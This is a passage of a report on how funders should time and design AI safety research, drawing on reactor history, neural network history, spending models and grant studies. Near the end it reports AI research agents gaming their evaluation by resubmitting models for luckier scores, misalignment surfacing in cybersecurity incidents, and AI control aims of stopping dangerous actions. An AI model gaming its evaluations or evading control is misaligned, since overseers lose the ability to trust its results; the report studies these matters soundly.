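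The navy's design reached the civilian market quickly. Admiral Hyman Rickover's team adapted a reactor meant for an aircraft carrier for the first American civilian plant, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania. According to Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design*, the plant was running less than four years after construction began. Cowan notes that the Atomic Energy Commission had wanted more research first. By the end of 1960, the United States had launched 13 nuclear ships and was building 33 more, so the navy's two main suppliers, Westinghouse and General Electric, had far more practice than anyone else. In the early 1960s they offered power stations at a fixed price and bore any unforeseen costs themselves. The American government subsidised only reactor types it had tested at home.

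Cowan's figures suggest how much such a lead could be worth. One estimate he cites is that completing a first plant cut the cost of later ones by 12%, and completing a second cut it by a further 4%. In 1954 Theodore Stern had compared the expected cost of electricity from several designs, in mills (tenths of a cent) per kilowatt-hour:

| Design | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Boiling water (light water) | 6.4 |
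| Fast breeder | 6.5 |
| Pressurised water (light water) | 6.8 |
| Sodium and graphite | 10.3 |

A 12% saving would easily decide a contest between the first three, but it wouldn't have made the sodium-graphite reactor competitive if Stern's estimates were right. He warned that even the gap between 6.4 and 10.3 might be within the margin of error. Light water therefore looked respectable before it had a commercial lead, and it might have won without the navy. However, Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* says that gas-cooled reactors at first seemed likely to dominate, and that they didn't for largely non-technical reasons.

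Without the navy, nuclear power would still have arrived, since Britain and France were developing their own gas-graphite reactors. More countries would probably have built gas-cooled or heavy-water plants, and light water would have spread more slowly. But the European programmes show that early government funding can fail. In a passage reproduced in Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*, Irvin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian describe a 15-year British and French effort to make gas-graphite the world standard. France sold the last such plant to Spain in 1967, and ten years later no manufacturer offered one. Canada kept its heavy-water design alive, however, so a determined government could preserve an alternative without making it dominant.

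The navy was also an unusual research funder because it ordered dozens of working reactors, which gave its suppliers years of experience building them. A grant for reactor theory would not have provided that experience, so this case is weaker support for funding early AI theory than it first appears.

### Neural networks after 1969

Neural networks, by contrast, went through a long period with little funding. Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, a simple network that learned to classify its inputs, in the late 1950s with support from the US Navy. In its basic form, it multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs yes if the total is above a threshold.

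In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what single-layer neural networks can't do. The most famous example is recognising when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose the inputs have weights *u* and *v*, and the network outputs yes when the weights of the inputs that are on add up to more than a threshold *t*. It must output no when both inputs are off, so *t* can't be negative. It must output yes when either input is on alone, so *u* and *v* must each be greater than *t*. But then *u* + *v* is also greater than *t*, and the network wrongly outputs yes when both are on. A network with an extra layer can solve the problem, but in 1969 researchers had no widely known way to train one.

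American funders already preferred symbolic AI, which programmed computers with explicit rules and logic, and over the next decade they gave neural networks little support. The book was probably not the only cause. Interest had begun to fade before it appeared, and Rosenblatt died in 1971. Research also continued outside the main American laboratories. Paul Werbos described backpropagation, a method for training networks with several layers, in his 1974 thesis, and Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan designed an ancestor of modern image-recognition networks at the end of the 1970s. Most AI researchers learned of backpropagation only after 1986.

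More funding could well have brought backpropagation into general use several years earlier. It is much less likely to have produced modern AI, because computers were far too slow. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that persuaded much of the field to adopt neural networks in 2012, took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations to train. The Cray-1, the leading supercomputer of 1976, could do at most 160 million a second, so training AlexNet on it would have taken about a century. Researchers also had no collection of a million labelled photographs to train it on.

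Early funding doesn't necessarily decide which design wins. Symbolic AI had most of the money, the best-known laboratories and its own specialised computers, yet it didn't lock neural networks out. In terms of Arthur's model, its returns seem to have levelled off, because adding more rules to a program eventually made it harder to maintain without making it much more capable. The funders' preference affected who worked on neural networks and when, more than it affected the eventual design.

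### What CIFAR changed

The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research charity, helped keep neural network research going when it was unpopular. Geoffrey Hinton belonged to CIFAR's first programme, on AI and robotics, and CIFAR quotes him as saying he moved to Canada in 1987 partly because it offered him a fellowship. According to CIFAR's *Our Story*, he approached it again in the early 2000s, and by early 2004 he was leading a new programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. Yoshua Bengio and David Fleet were among those who proposed it with him (CIFAR, 2024). Yann LeCun became a long-time member, and the programme, since renamed, has run for more than 20 years.

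CIFAR's money mostly connected people who already had university posts. Such contact can matter a great deal in an unpopular subject, where a researcher may have no nearby colleague who takes the work seriously. In 2006, Hinton and his collaborators published a way of training deep networks one layer at a time, which revived interest in them. Six years later, he and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a deep network called AlexNet in a contest to label photographs. Its error rate was about 15%, compared with 26% for the runner-up.

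CIFAR describes its part as "kickstarting the revolution" in AI, but funders have an incentive to overstate their successes. AlexNet didn't use the layer-by-layer method from 2006. It relied mainly on older ideas, a large set of labelled photographs assembled by researchers in the United States, and graphics chips that Nvidia had developed for video games. Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland, which wasn't part of the programme, had already used graphics chips to win image-recognition contests with similar networks in 2011.

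Deep learning would probably have broken through without CIFAR, perhaps a few years later. The programme may have had more effect on who led the field. Its members trained Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, and others who took senior jobs at the big technology companies.

CIFAR is still the best example in this report of a small, patient funder affecting AI. It backed people with a long-term question about how brains and machines learn, without insisting on a product. But cheap graphics chips were also about to make their approach much easier to use. Other small programmes may have kept equally promising ideas alive without such luck, and few people would now write about them.

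### Byrnes on what to understand first

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, thinks AI researchers should try to arrange discoveries in a safe order, which Hinton's group wasn't trying to do. His proposal, "differential intellectual progress", is to advance the kinds of understanding that help with safety before the kinds that mainly make AI more capable. This would count as steering even if everyone ended up building the same design, because it would change the order in which they developed its parts.

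Byrnes assumes that human-level AI will use an algorithm like the one in the human cortex and won't be a language model, an assumption many people reject. He thinks the cortex runs roughly one general learning algorithm, which builds a model of the world and uses it to plan. Older parts of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, supply the innate drives that make people enjoy food, dislike pain and want company. Someone could fully understand the learning algorithm and still not know how to give a machine decent motives. He gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing system that acts at random and never starts caring about anyone if its reward is always zero.

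He therefore wants researchers to work out how to shape an AI's motives before they finish explaining how the cortex learns. He believes they already know enough about the brain to begin. He also doubts they could catch up afterwards, because a new algorithm gets little attention until it works very well. At that point, companies could quickly use their existing chips, software and engineers to improve it. He thinks there might be only a couple of years, or no time at all, between widespread attention and serious danger.

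Suppose the learning algorithm needs ten more years of work and the problem of motives needs twelve. At that pace, the algorithm, which is the dangerous part, would be ready two years before the problem of motives is solved. Moving a few good researchers from the algorithm to the problem of motives could close the gap by slowing the first project and speeding up the second. These figures are invented, but they show why Byrnes addressed his argument to Dileep George, a scientist who works on the learning algorithm, and hoped he would switch, at least for a while.

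This plan is less demanding for a funder than Arthur's contest, because a solution for motives only has to be ready when developers need it, not defeat a rival design. But the two kinds of knowledge may be hard to separate. Byrnes accepts that some drives, such as curiosity, contribute to intelligence, so a better theory of drives could also produce more capable machines. Shifting a few people also leaves everyone else working on the learning algorithm.

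His assumption about language models matters too. George compares them to airships and his own approach to the Wright brothers' aeroplane. One reply to Byrnes was that nobody can yet know whether scaling up language models will fail, and that even a clumsy system might invent a better design. If so, AI systems could determine the order of discoveries. Byrnes answers that researchers who give his scenario only a 10% chance should still think it worth preparing for, which is reasonable if the work is as tractable as he believes.

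### Did hardware and customers make the choice?

A less hopeful explanation of AI's present design is that theorists had little chance of influencing it. The computer scientist Sara Hooker's 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery* argues that a research idea often wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had most of the basic ideas by the end of the 1980s, but the computers of the time ran neural networks poorly and were better suited to symbolic programs.

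Graphics chips changed this because they do many simple calculations at once, as neural networks require. In 2012 Google trained a very large network on 16,000 processor cores spread over 1,000 machines. A year later, researchers at Stanford and Nvidia trained one of similar size on three machines with graphics chips. The people who paid for most of those chips' early development wanted better video games, much as the navy had wanted submarines. Transformers benefited even more than the recurrent networks they replaced, because they can process all the words in a training text at once.

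If agent foundations had produced a safer kind of AI in 2012 that ran 100 times more slowly than a neural network on the same chips, a company that adopted it would have had to spend $100 million to match what a competitor could do for $1 million. Customers would not have paid the difference for a safety benefit they couldn't see. As neural networks improved, companies would have spent the revenue from them on more chips and engineers, and the safer design would have fallen further behind. MIRI began looking for new foundations in 2017, when neural network developers had already been improving their systems and reinvesting the revenue for about five years.

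This argument is strong against theories that require an entirely different kind of machine, but weaker against theories that would change how companies use the machines they have. Most developers of language systems moved from recurrent networks to transformers within a few years of 2017, because both ran on the same chips and the new design was plainly better. They also adopted reinforcement learning from human feedback, which fitted their existing models and improved their products. So lock-in seems strongest in the hardware and the general method of training, and much weaker in the details of model design and training. A theory about which network to train, or how to train it, could still have had some influence at a tolerable cost.

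Hooker wants to make it cheaper and quicker to try ideas that don't suit current chips. A philanthropist could pay for some of that. Designing a specialised chip typically costs tens of millions of dollars, less than Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution. But the chip would also need software, a manufacturer and eventually customers, and here the funder would be competing with some of the richest companies in the world.

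### A new direction can be a worse one

Funding that successfully steers a technology may not make it safer. The navy chose light-water reactors because they suited submarines, and civilian reactors then inherited the design. Understanding Society's *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018) argues that this blocked other reactors that were safer and more economical. *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* argues that engineers' dependence on light water kept them from developing a safer design, even after severe accidents.

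Those judgements are uncertain, because people have decades of experience with the faults of light-water reactors and much less with those of the alternatives, especially designs that exist mainly on paper. Not every alternative was safer, either. The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl used graphite to slow its neutrons. The same caution applies to the symbolic systems that neural networks replaced. People can read these systems' rules, which might make them safer, but nobody has built one capable enough to show whether that would help with a dangerous AI.

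CIFAR supported scientists who wanted to understand learning, which is close to what critics of applied safety work now recommend. But those scientists helped produce very capable systems that nobody fully understands. Geoffrey Hinton, one of them, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. He had left Google the year before to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and said that part of him regretted his life's work.

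A funder who wants to promote safety therefore needs to judge well which design is safer, as well as time the funding well. In the example with two kinds of buyers, one well-timed payment raised the backed design's chances by 12.5 percentage points. If the funder has a 60% chance of backing the safer design, that design's chances rise by an expected 12.5 × (0.6 − 0.4), or 2.5 points. At 90% the expected gain is 10 points, and at 50% it is zero regardless of timing.

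## When is early foundational work worth more than later applied work?

Early research has more time to lead to useful results, but the people who choose it know less about what will be needed. The philosopher Toby Ord analysed this trade-off for the Global Priorities Project in 2014, shortly before large donors began to fund AI safety.

Ord's case for waiting was that people predict distant needs less well than near ones. Someone might spend ten years on making self-improving AI safe and then find that another risk was greater, that a different part of the problem mattered more, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it plausible that specific research was worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as it would be later.

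Ord also saw reasons to start early. If a field is heading in the wrong direction, correcting it early wastes less work. New skills and better organisations are useful for longer if they are developed sooner. An hour spent recruiting people could bring in a hundred hours of later work. He guessed that early work of these kinds could be worth ten times as much as the same work later. The other tenfold figure is also a guess.

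Ord's other reason, serial depth, is the most important one for foundational research. Suppose a theory needs five results, each of which builds on the one before and takes at least two years, however many people work on it. A group that starts ten years before AGI can just finish, while one that starts four years before can complete at most two results, whatever its budget. But Ord was less sure of this factor than of any other, and the business examples he knew suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

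He concluded that people should spend the next decade mainly on direction, skills and growth, and leave most research on specific risks for later. Open Philanthropy's early grants to training programmes and young research centres fit this advice, whether or not anyone there was following it. So a funder in 2015 could have passed over theory because of timing rather than prestige.

Ord made exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is real, earns academic respect, or gives a new movement something to gather around. One reader added that people attract researchers by doing interesting research rather than only talking about it. Foundational work can do all of these things. The theory of corrigibility, for example, arguably showed whether a risk was real.

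### Which early ideas survived?

Some sceptics go much further than Ord. They argue that people would know little more about AGI today if they had spent a thousand times more on symbolic AI thirty years ago, and that present language models may be as far from AGI as symbolic AI was. If so, people could learn more from $1 million spent in ten or fifteen years, once they know how AGI works, than from a billionaire's whole fortune spent now, and they would lose almost nothing by waiting.

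History gives this argument some support. Symbolic researchers wrote enormous collections of rules, and today's leading models make almost no use of them. But other ideas from before deep learning have lasted:

- Game-playing programs have searched ahead through possible moves since the 1950s, and DeepMind's AlphaGo combined that kind of search with neural networks.
- Researchers began building programs that check mathematical proofs in the 1960s. Their successors now check proofs that AI systems write.
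- The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that a machine might pursue the purpose people gave it when they really wanted something else. Developers now see this whenever a model finds a way to score well without doing its task.
- Watanabe's statistics and the physicists' computational mechanics both proved useful for studying transformers, which came later.

Most of the early ideas that lasted are clearly stated problems or mathematics that didn't depend on one kind of AI. This is encouraging for foundational research, but less so for large early budgets. Wiener's warning, for example, needed no theorem and very little money. Extra money also tends to go to whatever methods are popular at the time, so most of a thousandfold increase would probably have gone to more work on rule-based systems. The ideas that lasted are also easy to list because people have forgotten most of the others.

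The sceptics' argument applies at least as strongly to applied work. If AGI turns out to be very different from current models, tests and safeguards for those models will become obsolete sooner than general theory. If it turns out to be similar, applied work has a good chance of remaining useful, but then the comparison with symbolic AI fails.

### How fast should a funder spend?

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) uses a mathematical model to calculate when to spend money on AGI safety. In the model, a single funder controls all the money meant for AI risk and divides it each year between research, influence over AI developers, and savings. Research and influence build up into "preparedness". As preparedness increases, the chance that AGI goes well rises slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again.

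The funder wants the largest possible total, over all future years *t*, of

(chance that AGI arrives in year *t*) × (chance that it goes well, given preparedness in year *t*) × *e*^(−0.02*t*)

The last term shrinks by about 2% a year, to allow for other disasters that would make the work useless. Cook supplied the main estimates:

- Savings grow by 20% a year at first and eventually by 8.5%.
- Doubling a year's research budget produces only 1.23 times as much new research.
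- Research loses about 3% of its value each year, while influence loses half its value in under three years.

Cook and Corlouer then calculated the best spending plan for different arrival dates and levels of difficulty. The table shows the average share of its money the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030.

| Median date for AGI | Safety is easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
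| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5–6.5% |

They estimate actual spending at 1% to 3% a year, below every figure in the table. The expected date of AGI matters most when safety is hard. In that case, a funder who expects AGI soon has to spend quickly or not at all, while one who expects it in 2050 does better by saving until it can afford to reach the steep part of the curve.

Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, estimated how much a funder gains from a better forecast of AI timelines. A funder that was almost certain of a median around 2039, then learned that 2027 was right, could improve its results by 35% to 40% by changing its spending plan. A funder that made the opposite correction could improve its results by about 20%. Changing its confidence in either forecast by less than ten percentage points made almost no difference.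 So a funder can plan without a precise date, but its results suffer considerably if it is confident in the wrong one.

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* uses a model with about 40 inputs, and Cook says he thought about some of them for only five minutes. The model leaves out most research that other people do. One reader noticed that in a second version of the model, people start working at full capacity only after the most likely date for AGI has passed, and wondered whether this refuted the model. The estimate of how much money the funder might have also soon became outdated. More than half of the $32.3 billion behind it was Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune, which collapsed with FTX the following month. The risk of losing savings is another reason to spend early.

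Cook and Corlouer treat research as a single stock, so their results are about when to spend, not whether to fund theory or engineering. Their estimate of how fast research loses value is still useful here. Cook guesses that 1% to 30% of today's research on language models would still be useful if AGI came in 2050, which means it loses 3% to 12% of its value a year. The main calculation uses the optimistic 3%.

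Applying the same figures to the sceptics' example gives a rough check. A budget a thousand times larger produces about eight times as much research (1,000^0.3). After thirty years, 41% of it would still be useful at the slower rate of decay and 3% at the faster one. The useful research left would therefore be between a fifth and three times what one ordinary year's budget could produce today. The sceptics seem about right for research that depends heavily on the methods of its time. Research on idealised agents might decay more slowly, although it may also have been less relevant to begin with.

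### Ten years or two?

Suppose a funder can fund only one of two projects that cost the same. The foundational project takes ten years and has a 10% chance of producing something worth 100 units. The applied project takes two years and has a 50% chance of producing something worth 10 units. Either project is worth nothing if AGI arrives before it finishes. If both would finish before AGI arrives, the foundational project has an expected value of 10 units and the applied project 5.

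The simplest forecast gives AGI the same chance of arriving each year, provided it hasn't arrived already. Three forecasts of this kind give the following results:

| Even chance of AGI within | Chance of no AGI for 2 years | Chance of no AGI for 10 years | Value of applied project | Value of foundational project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 76% | 25% | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| 10 years | 87% | 50% | 4.4 | 5.0 |
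| 25 years | 95% | 76% | 4.7 | 7.6 |

The foundational project is worth twice as much as the applied one if both finish, so it is the better choice if AGI, having not arrived in the first two years, has more than a 50% chance of not arriving in the following eight.

Forecasts have fallen on both sides of that line. Ord cited a survey of 174 experts whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading AI researchers. In October 2022, the median on the forecasting site Metaculus was also 2040. By July 2026, Metaculus's forecast for the first general AI system was October 2032. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median of 2050 from its expert panel, using a demanding definition and assuming that AGI arrives this century. The institute has said that recent test results suggest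 its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

In this example, a funder who believed the 2014 survey should have preferred the foundational project by a wide margin. A funder who believes Metaculus today should choose the applied project, by 4.0 to 3.1, while one who believes the expert panel should still choose the foundational project. Most experts in 2014 thought there was plenty of time, which weakens one excuse for neglecting foundational work then, though it doesn't show that a good project was available.

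The median can also be misleading. Some people expect companies either to reach AGI soon with present methods or to get stuck for decades. If such a person gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving within two years, 50% within five, and only 52% within ten, the foundational project is worth 4.8 and the applied one 4.5, even though the median is five years away.

People often disagree more about whether theory can succeed than about when AGI will arrive. If there is an even chance of AGI within five years, the foundational project needs a 15% chance of success to match the applied one, but it needs only 6% if the even chance is within 25 years. Dewey gave MIRI's theory about a 10% chance of significantly helping, but someone who puts the chance at 1% should choose the applied project under all three forecasts.

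The funder could also save the money for eight years and then pay for applied work. That work would finish in year ten, at the same time as the foundational project, so the date of AGI would no longer affect which is better. If savings grow by 5% a year after inflation, they would buy 1.48 times as much applied research, worth 7.4 units compared with the foundational project's 10. The funder would also know more by then, and saving would be better if that knowledge made the applied work more than 35% more valuable. Ord's guess of a tenfold gain is far above that. However, a field that saved everything would have trouble spending the money well in year eight, because nobody would have trained the experienced researchers it needed.

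### Safety work in the last months before AGI

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, studies timing over months instead of decades. An AI company divides its computing power between making models more capable, making them safer, and serving customers. Meanwhile its AI advances from automating coding to outperforming the top human experts. A regulator tries to minimise the chance that people lose control of AI, while limiting how much service customers lose and how long any advance slips. Gan proves four main results:

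1. Safety research gains the same direct benefit from extra computing power whether it comes from customers or from capabilities research. Taking it from capabilities research also slows AI down, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up but leaves people exposed to each level of AI for longer.
2. The cheaper source depends on how much more service customers would get once the company reaches its goal. If they would gain a lot, delay is expensive and customers should give up the computing power instead.
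3. As the regulator accepts larger losses for customers, capabilities research eventually becomes the cheaper source, as long as slowing it still reduces the danger enough.
4. Under certain conditions, safety's share of computing power should start high relative to the customers' share and then fall.

The fourth result is the most relevant to early research. Gan assumes that safety knowledge reduces all later danger by the same proportion. If 8 units of danger lie ahead, a discovery that halves the remaining danger removes 4 units if it is made now, but only 2 if it is made after half the danger has passed.

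Gan's numerical example uses a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. AI takes 18 months to go from one milestone to the other, with a 75% chance that people lose control. The company starts with 50% of its computing power in capabilities research, 5% in safety and 45% serving customers. If customers give up 11.5% of the service they would have received in that period, safety's share can rise to about 15% throughout, and the risk falls to 58%. If customers give up the same total but safety gets more of it early, the risk falls to 51%. With a starting risk of 25%, the early plan lowers it to 14%.

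These numbers follow from the scenario's assumptions, and Gan says they aren't estimates. In the main version, safety knowledge never goes out of date, an assumption the sceptics dispute. Eighteen months is also far too short to develop a theory that takes ten years. The model therefore supports starting useful safety work promptly once AI begins to advance quickly, but it gives little reason to have funded theory in 2015.

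Bostrom (2026) finds that, under many assumptions, the best course is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. Such a pause would help applied researchers most, because they would have the real system to study. But he warns that badly run pauses could do more harm than good.

Gan's fourth result can also reverse if safety research becomes productive enough as AI improves. Its productivity would have to more than triple over the 18 months, since the threefold rise Gan tested wasn't enough. That might have seemed unlikely a few years ago.

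### What automated research changes

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether AI agents can do alignment research, using ten known faults, including deception, flattery and giving in to attempts to bypass safeguards. For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model. Each attempt took about half an hour on one chip. The agents shared their results and worked for up to 48 hours.

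Chen and colleagues scored a method by how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score it closed. If a model started at 60% and reached 90%, the method had closed three-quarters of the gap. They combined three to five benchmarks so that a method scored zero if any one of them did not improve. They also rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, and kept one safety benchmark hidden from the agents.

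The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. They improved results on the hidden benchmarks and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one of seven faults. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, after about six hours on average. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

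The comparison was unequal. The humans got one attempt and couldn't see how it performed, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck raised it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems. A fairer test compared 30 runs in which agents started from a human idea with 30 in which they chose their own direction, and the human ideas made no difference. Wen, Qiu and colleagues had earlier reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that agents outperformed human researchers on another alignment problem, training a strong model using only a weaker one's supervision.

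In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After 60 hours it had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. It used only about 2,400 training examples. But the trial measured just ten faults, and nobody tested whether the improvement would last through further training.

Most of this is applied research, so automation may lower the value of paying people for applied work first. But AI systems are also getting much better at theory. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026) reports that its AI solved or made substantial progress on ten long-standing problems. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's estimate that finding the solutions would have cost roughly $2,000 at its prices for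 an existing model. People then used the same model to prepare the manuscripts. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, 2026). Many came with proofs that a computer can check, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

If this continues, a funder who pays for ten years of human theory may gain nothing, because machines might have produced the same theory by year ten anyway. In the worked example, with an even chance of AGI within 25 years, applied work becomes the better choice if the chance that machines would do so is above 38%. With an even chance of AGI within ten years, the threshold is 13%. Both figures assume that nobody automates the applied project during its own two years, which the August experiment makes doubtful.

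Automation also weakens the argument from serial depth. Five successive results that take people ten years might take machines ten months. But that only helps if the machines become good enough at this research before AI becomes dangerous, and if developers leave them enough time to do it.

Choosing what to work on may remain hard for longer. In the August experiment, people picked the faults and the benchmarks, and the agents then searched for methods. Chen and colleagues point out that the agents have nothing to improve if a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. Failures that appear only after days of work would also make each attempt much slower. Willison (2026) quotes an account of the mathematician Terence Tao's view that people in his field will keep "the creative parts" while AI does most of the technical work. Logical induction shows why that division might matter for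 alignment, because its inventors had to think of testing beliefs against traders before they had any theorem to prove. An AI that excels at proofs may be much less useful until somebody finds such a definition.

Checking is also hard. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that research-level proofs are difficult to verify without expert review. Formal proofs reduce that problem, though they can't show that an alignment theorem is about the right thing. Monitoring also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. More determined cheating could be harder to catch.

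After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic admitted that its audits before release had given it no warning of misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for that behaviour, which automated researchers can now use to work on reducing it, but those tests didn't exist before the incidents. Early funding is still clearly useful if it helps people recognise such failures beforehand and work out how to measure them. The case for funding long proofs that a machine may soon finish in an afternoon is much weaker than it was in 2014.

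## How can a funder pay for research without near-term results?

A funder who wants to support research that may take years to produce results has to decide whom to fund, for how long, and what would justify stopping. AI safety is too young and small a field to provide much evidence about these choices. Economists have studied them in American medical research, where the National Institutes of Health (NIH) makes thousands of grants a year and researchers can trace the results for decades.

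### Long grants and tolerance of failure

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private charity, picks scientists rather than projects. It supports them for five years, usually renews them at least once, and gives those it drops about two years of funding to wind down their work. A standard NIH grant lasts three to five years, pays for a particular project, and is hard to renew without results. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared 73 scientists whom the institute appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 others who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers.

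After adjusting for the scientists' earlier records, Azoulay and colleagues found that the institute's scientists published 39% more papers than the prize winners and 96% more papers that ranked in the top 1% for citations. They also moved into newer subjects. They published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment, but this is roughly in line with the difference in total papers, so it is only modest evidence that they took more risks.

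The institute chose its scientists carefully, and statistical adjustment may not remove all of the advantage this gave it. Besides the extra time, they got more money, more freedom and more detailed feedback, so the comparison can't show which of these mattered.

Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, tried to isolate the effect of a grant's length. They asked academics how hypothetical grants of random size and length would change their research. Longer grants made people more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. Larger and longer grants both made people less concerned with speed. The effects were mostly small, though, and answers about hypothetical grants may not match what researchers would do with real ones.

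The result about tenure matters for AI safety because many of the field's theorists depend on a series of temporary grants. Someone with three years of funding and no job afterwards still needs something to show the next employer. A funder who wants such a person to take risks may have to offer a long-term position, or at least promise money for the period after a failure. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute also selects people who have already done outstanding work, and few people in agent foundations have a record that outside reviewers would accept as equivalent.

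### The price of changing direction

The NIH funds ideas that scientists propose themselves, but it also puts out calls for research on narrow topics, such as brain tumours in children, and sets aside money for them. In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, Myers (2019) describes how he used these calls to estimate how much grant money it takes to get a scientist to change subject. He measured how closely each call matched a scientist's earlier papers, then looked at who applied. If scientists compete for $3 million on a familiar topic but ignore the same sum on an unfamiliar one, we can infer from their choices how much more money they would need to switch.

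The calls typically offered $2 million to $3 million. Myers estimated that a scientist would have to expect about $4 million to make a 30% change in subject, a common size of change in his data. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) gives the abstract of an earlier version of the study, in which a qualitatively small shift of one standard deviation required four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year.

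Familiarity with a topic influenced scientists' decisions to apply far more than money did. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being among the 1% of scientists closest to a topic had about 100 times as much effect on applying as being at the 80th percentile.

Myers also compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the topic the NIH wanted, but both effects faded after four or five years. Myers (2020) found in *The Elasticity of Science* that targeted calls attracted more productive scientists, so the calls may still be worth their cost.

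The $4 million figure is probably much too high for alignment theory. A biologist who changes subject may have to replace equipment, staff and years of laboratory technique, while a mathematician can keep most of what they use. But familiarity with the subject probably matters in alignment theory too. A funder can save money by recruiting people before they specialise, or by finding established researchers whose subject is already close to a safety problem. Adam Shai and his colleagues, for example, applied an existing theory from physics to neural networks.

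A grant may also make more of a difference in AI safety than in medicine, because rejected agent theorists have far fewer other funders to turn to. Winning a standard NIH grant, worth about $1.7 million, leads to only about one extra paper over the next five years, apparently because many rejected applicants find money elsewhere.

### Do basic grants lead to less practical use?

In *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research*, Li, Azoulay and Sampat (2017) tested whether a medical funder gains by choosing work with an obvious use. They checked whether private companies' patents cited papers from 365,380 grants, almost all those the NIH made from 1980 to 2007. About 31% of the grants had papers cited by at least one such patent, including 35% of grants aimed at a disease and 30% of the rest.

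Other ways of separating basic from applied work made even less difference. Research with patients and research without them led to patents at almost identical rates. Research without patients seemed to keep producing new links to patents on approved drugs after the links from patient research had levelled off.

Patents are an imperfect measure, because a company may cite a paper for legal reasons without having learned much from it. Li and colleagues also counted only direct citations. If a patent cited only a later paper that built on a basic discovery, they did not count that patent toward the grant that funded the discovery. The study may well understate the value of basic research, but it does not support the claim that basic research is much more useful than applied research.

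AI safety is unlikely to produce comparable evidence soon. If the same gap of 35% to 30% existed there, a funder would need about 1,400 grants of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting it, and Coefficient Giving made just over 200 technical safety grants in 2025. The comparison also depends on drug companies searching academic biology for things they can sell. AI developers have less reason to search for a theorem about corrigibility, so a safety funder may have to pay somebody to connect such work to practice.

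### The Alignment Project

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025. Its partners include CIFAR, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, and companies such as Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft. OpenAI provides about a fifth of the project's £27 million.

AISI's *The Alignment Project* prioritizes stopping AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they try to, and designing systems that don't try. AISI seeks help with both from researchers who may never have thought about alignment, in fields including learning theory, game theory and computational complexity.

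Complexity theory, for example, is already close to the problem. Its researchers study, among other things, how someone with little time can check the claims of someone with much more. In a debate between two AIs, a judge who can't check a proof of 1,000 steps might need to check only the one step that the opposing AI calls false. This works only if the opponent can find the error and the argument divides into steps that the judge can check. When those conditions hold is a mathematical question that a complexity theorist could work on without first learning a new subject.

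AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It judged them on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability, and shortlisted 101. It then helped those applicants improve their budgets, plans and explanations of how the work would reduce risk. Expert reviewers and a moderation board chose 60, about 7% of the total. A British government announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, says the winners are in eight countries and promises a second round in summer 2026.

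Theoretical work could have trouble meeting the "actionability" criterion, depending on how reviewers interpret it. The scheduling could also be a problem. AISI's *How to apply* set a deadline of 10 September 2025 for first applications and scheduled the first decisions for 17 September. Reviewers can spot an ineligible project in a week, but they need longer to understand an unfamiliar theory. Very unusual ideas may have been at a disadvantage in this process, as they seem to have been in the medical grant competition that Boudreau and colleagues studied.

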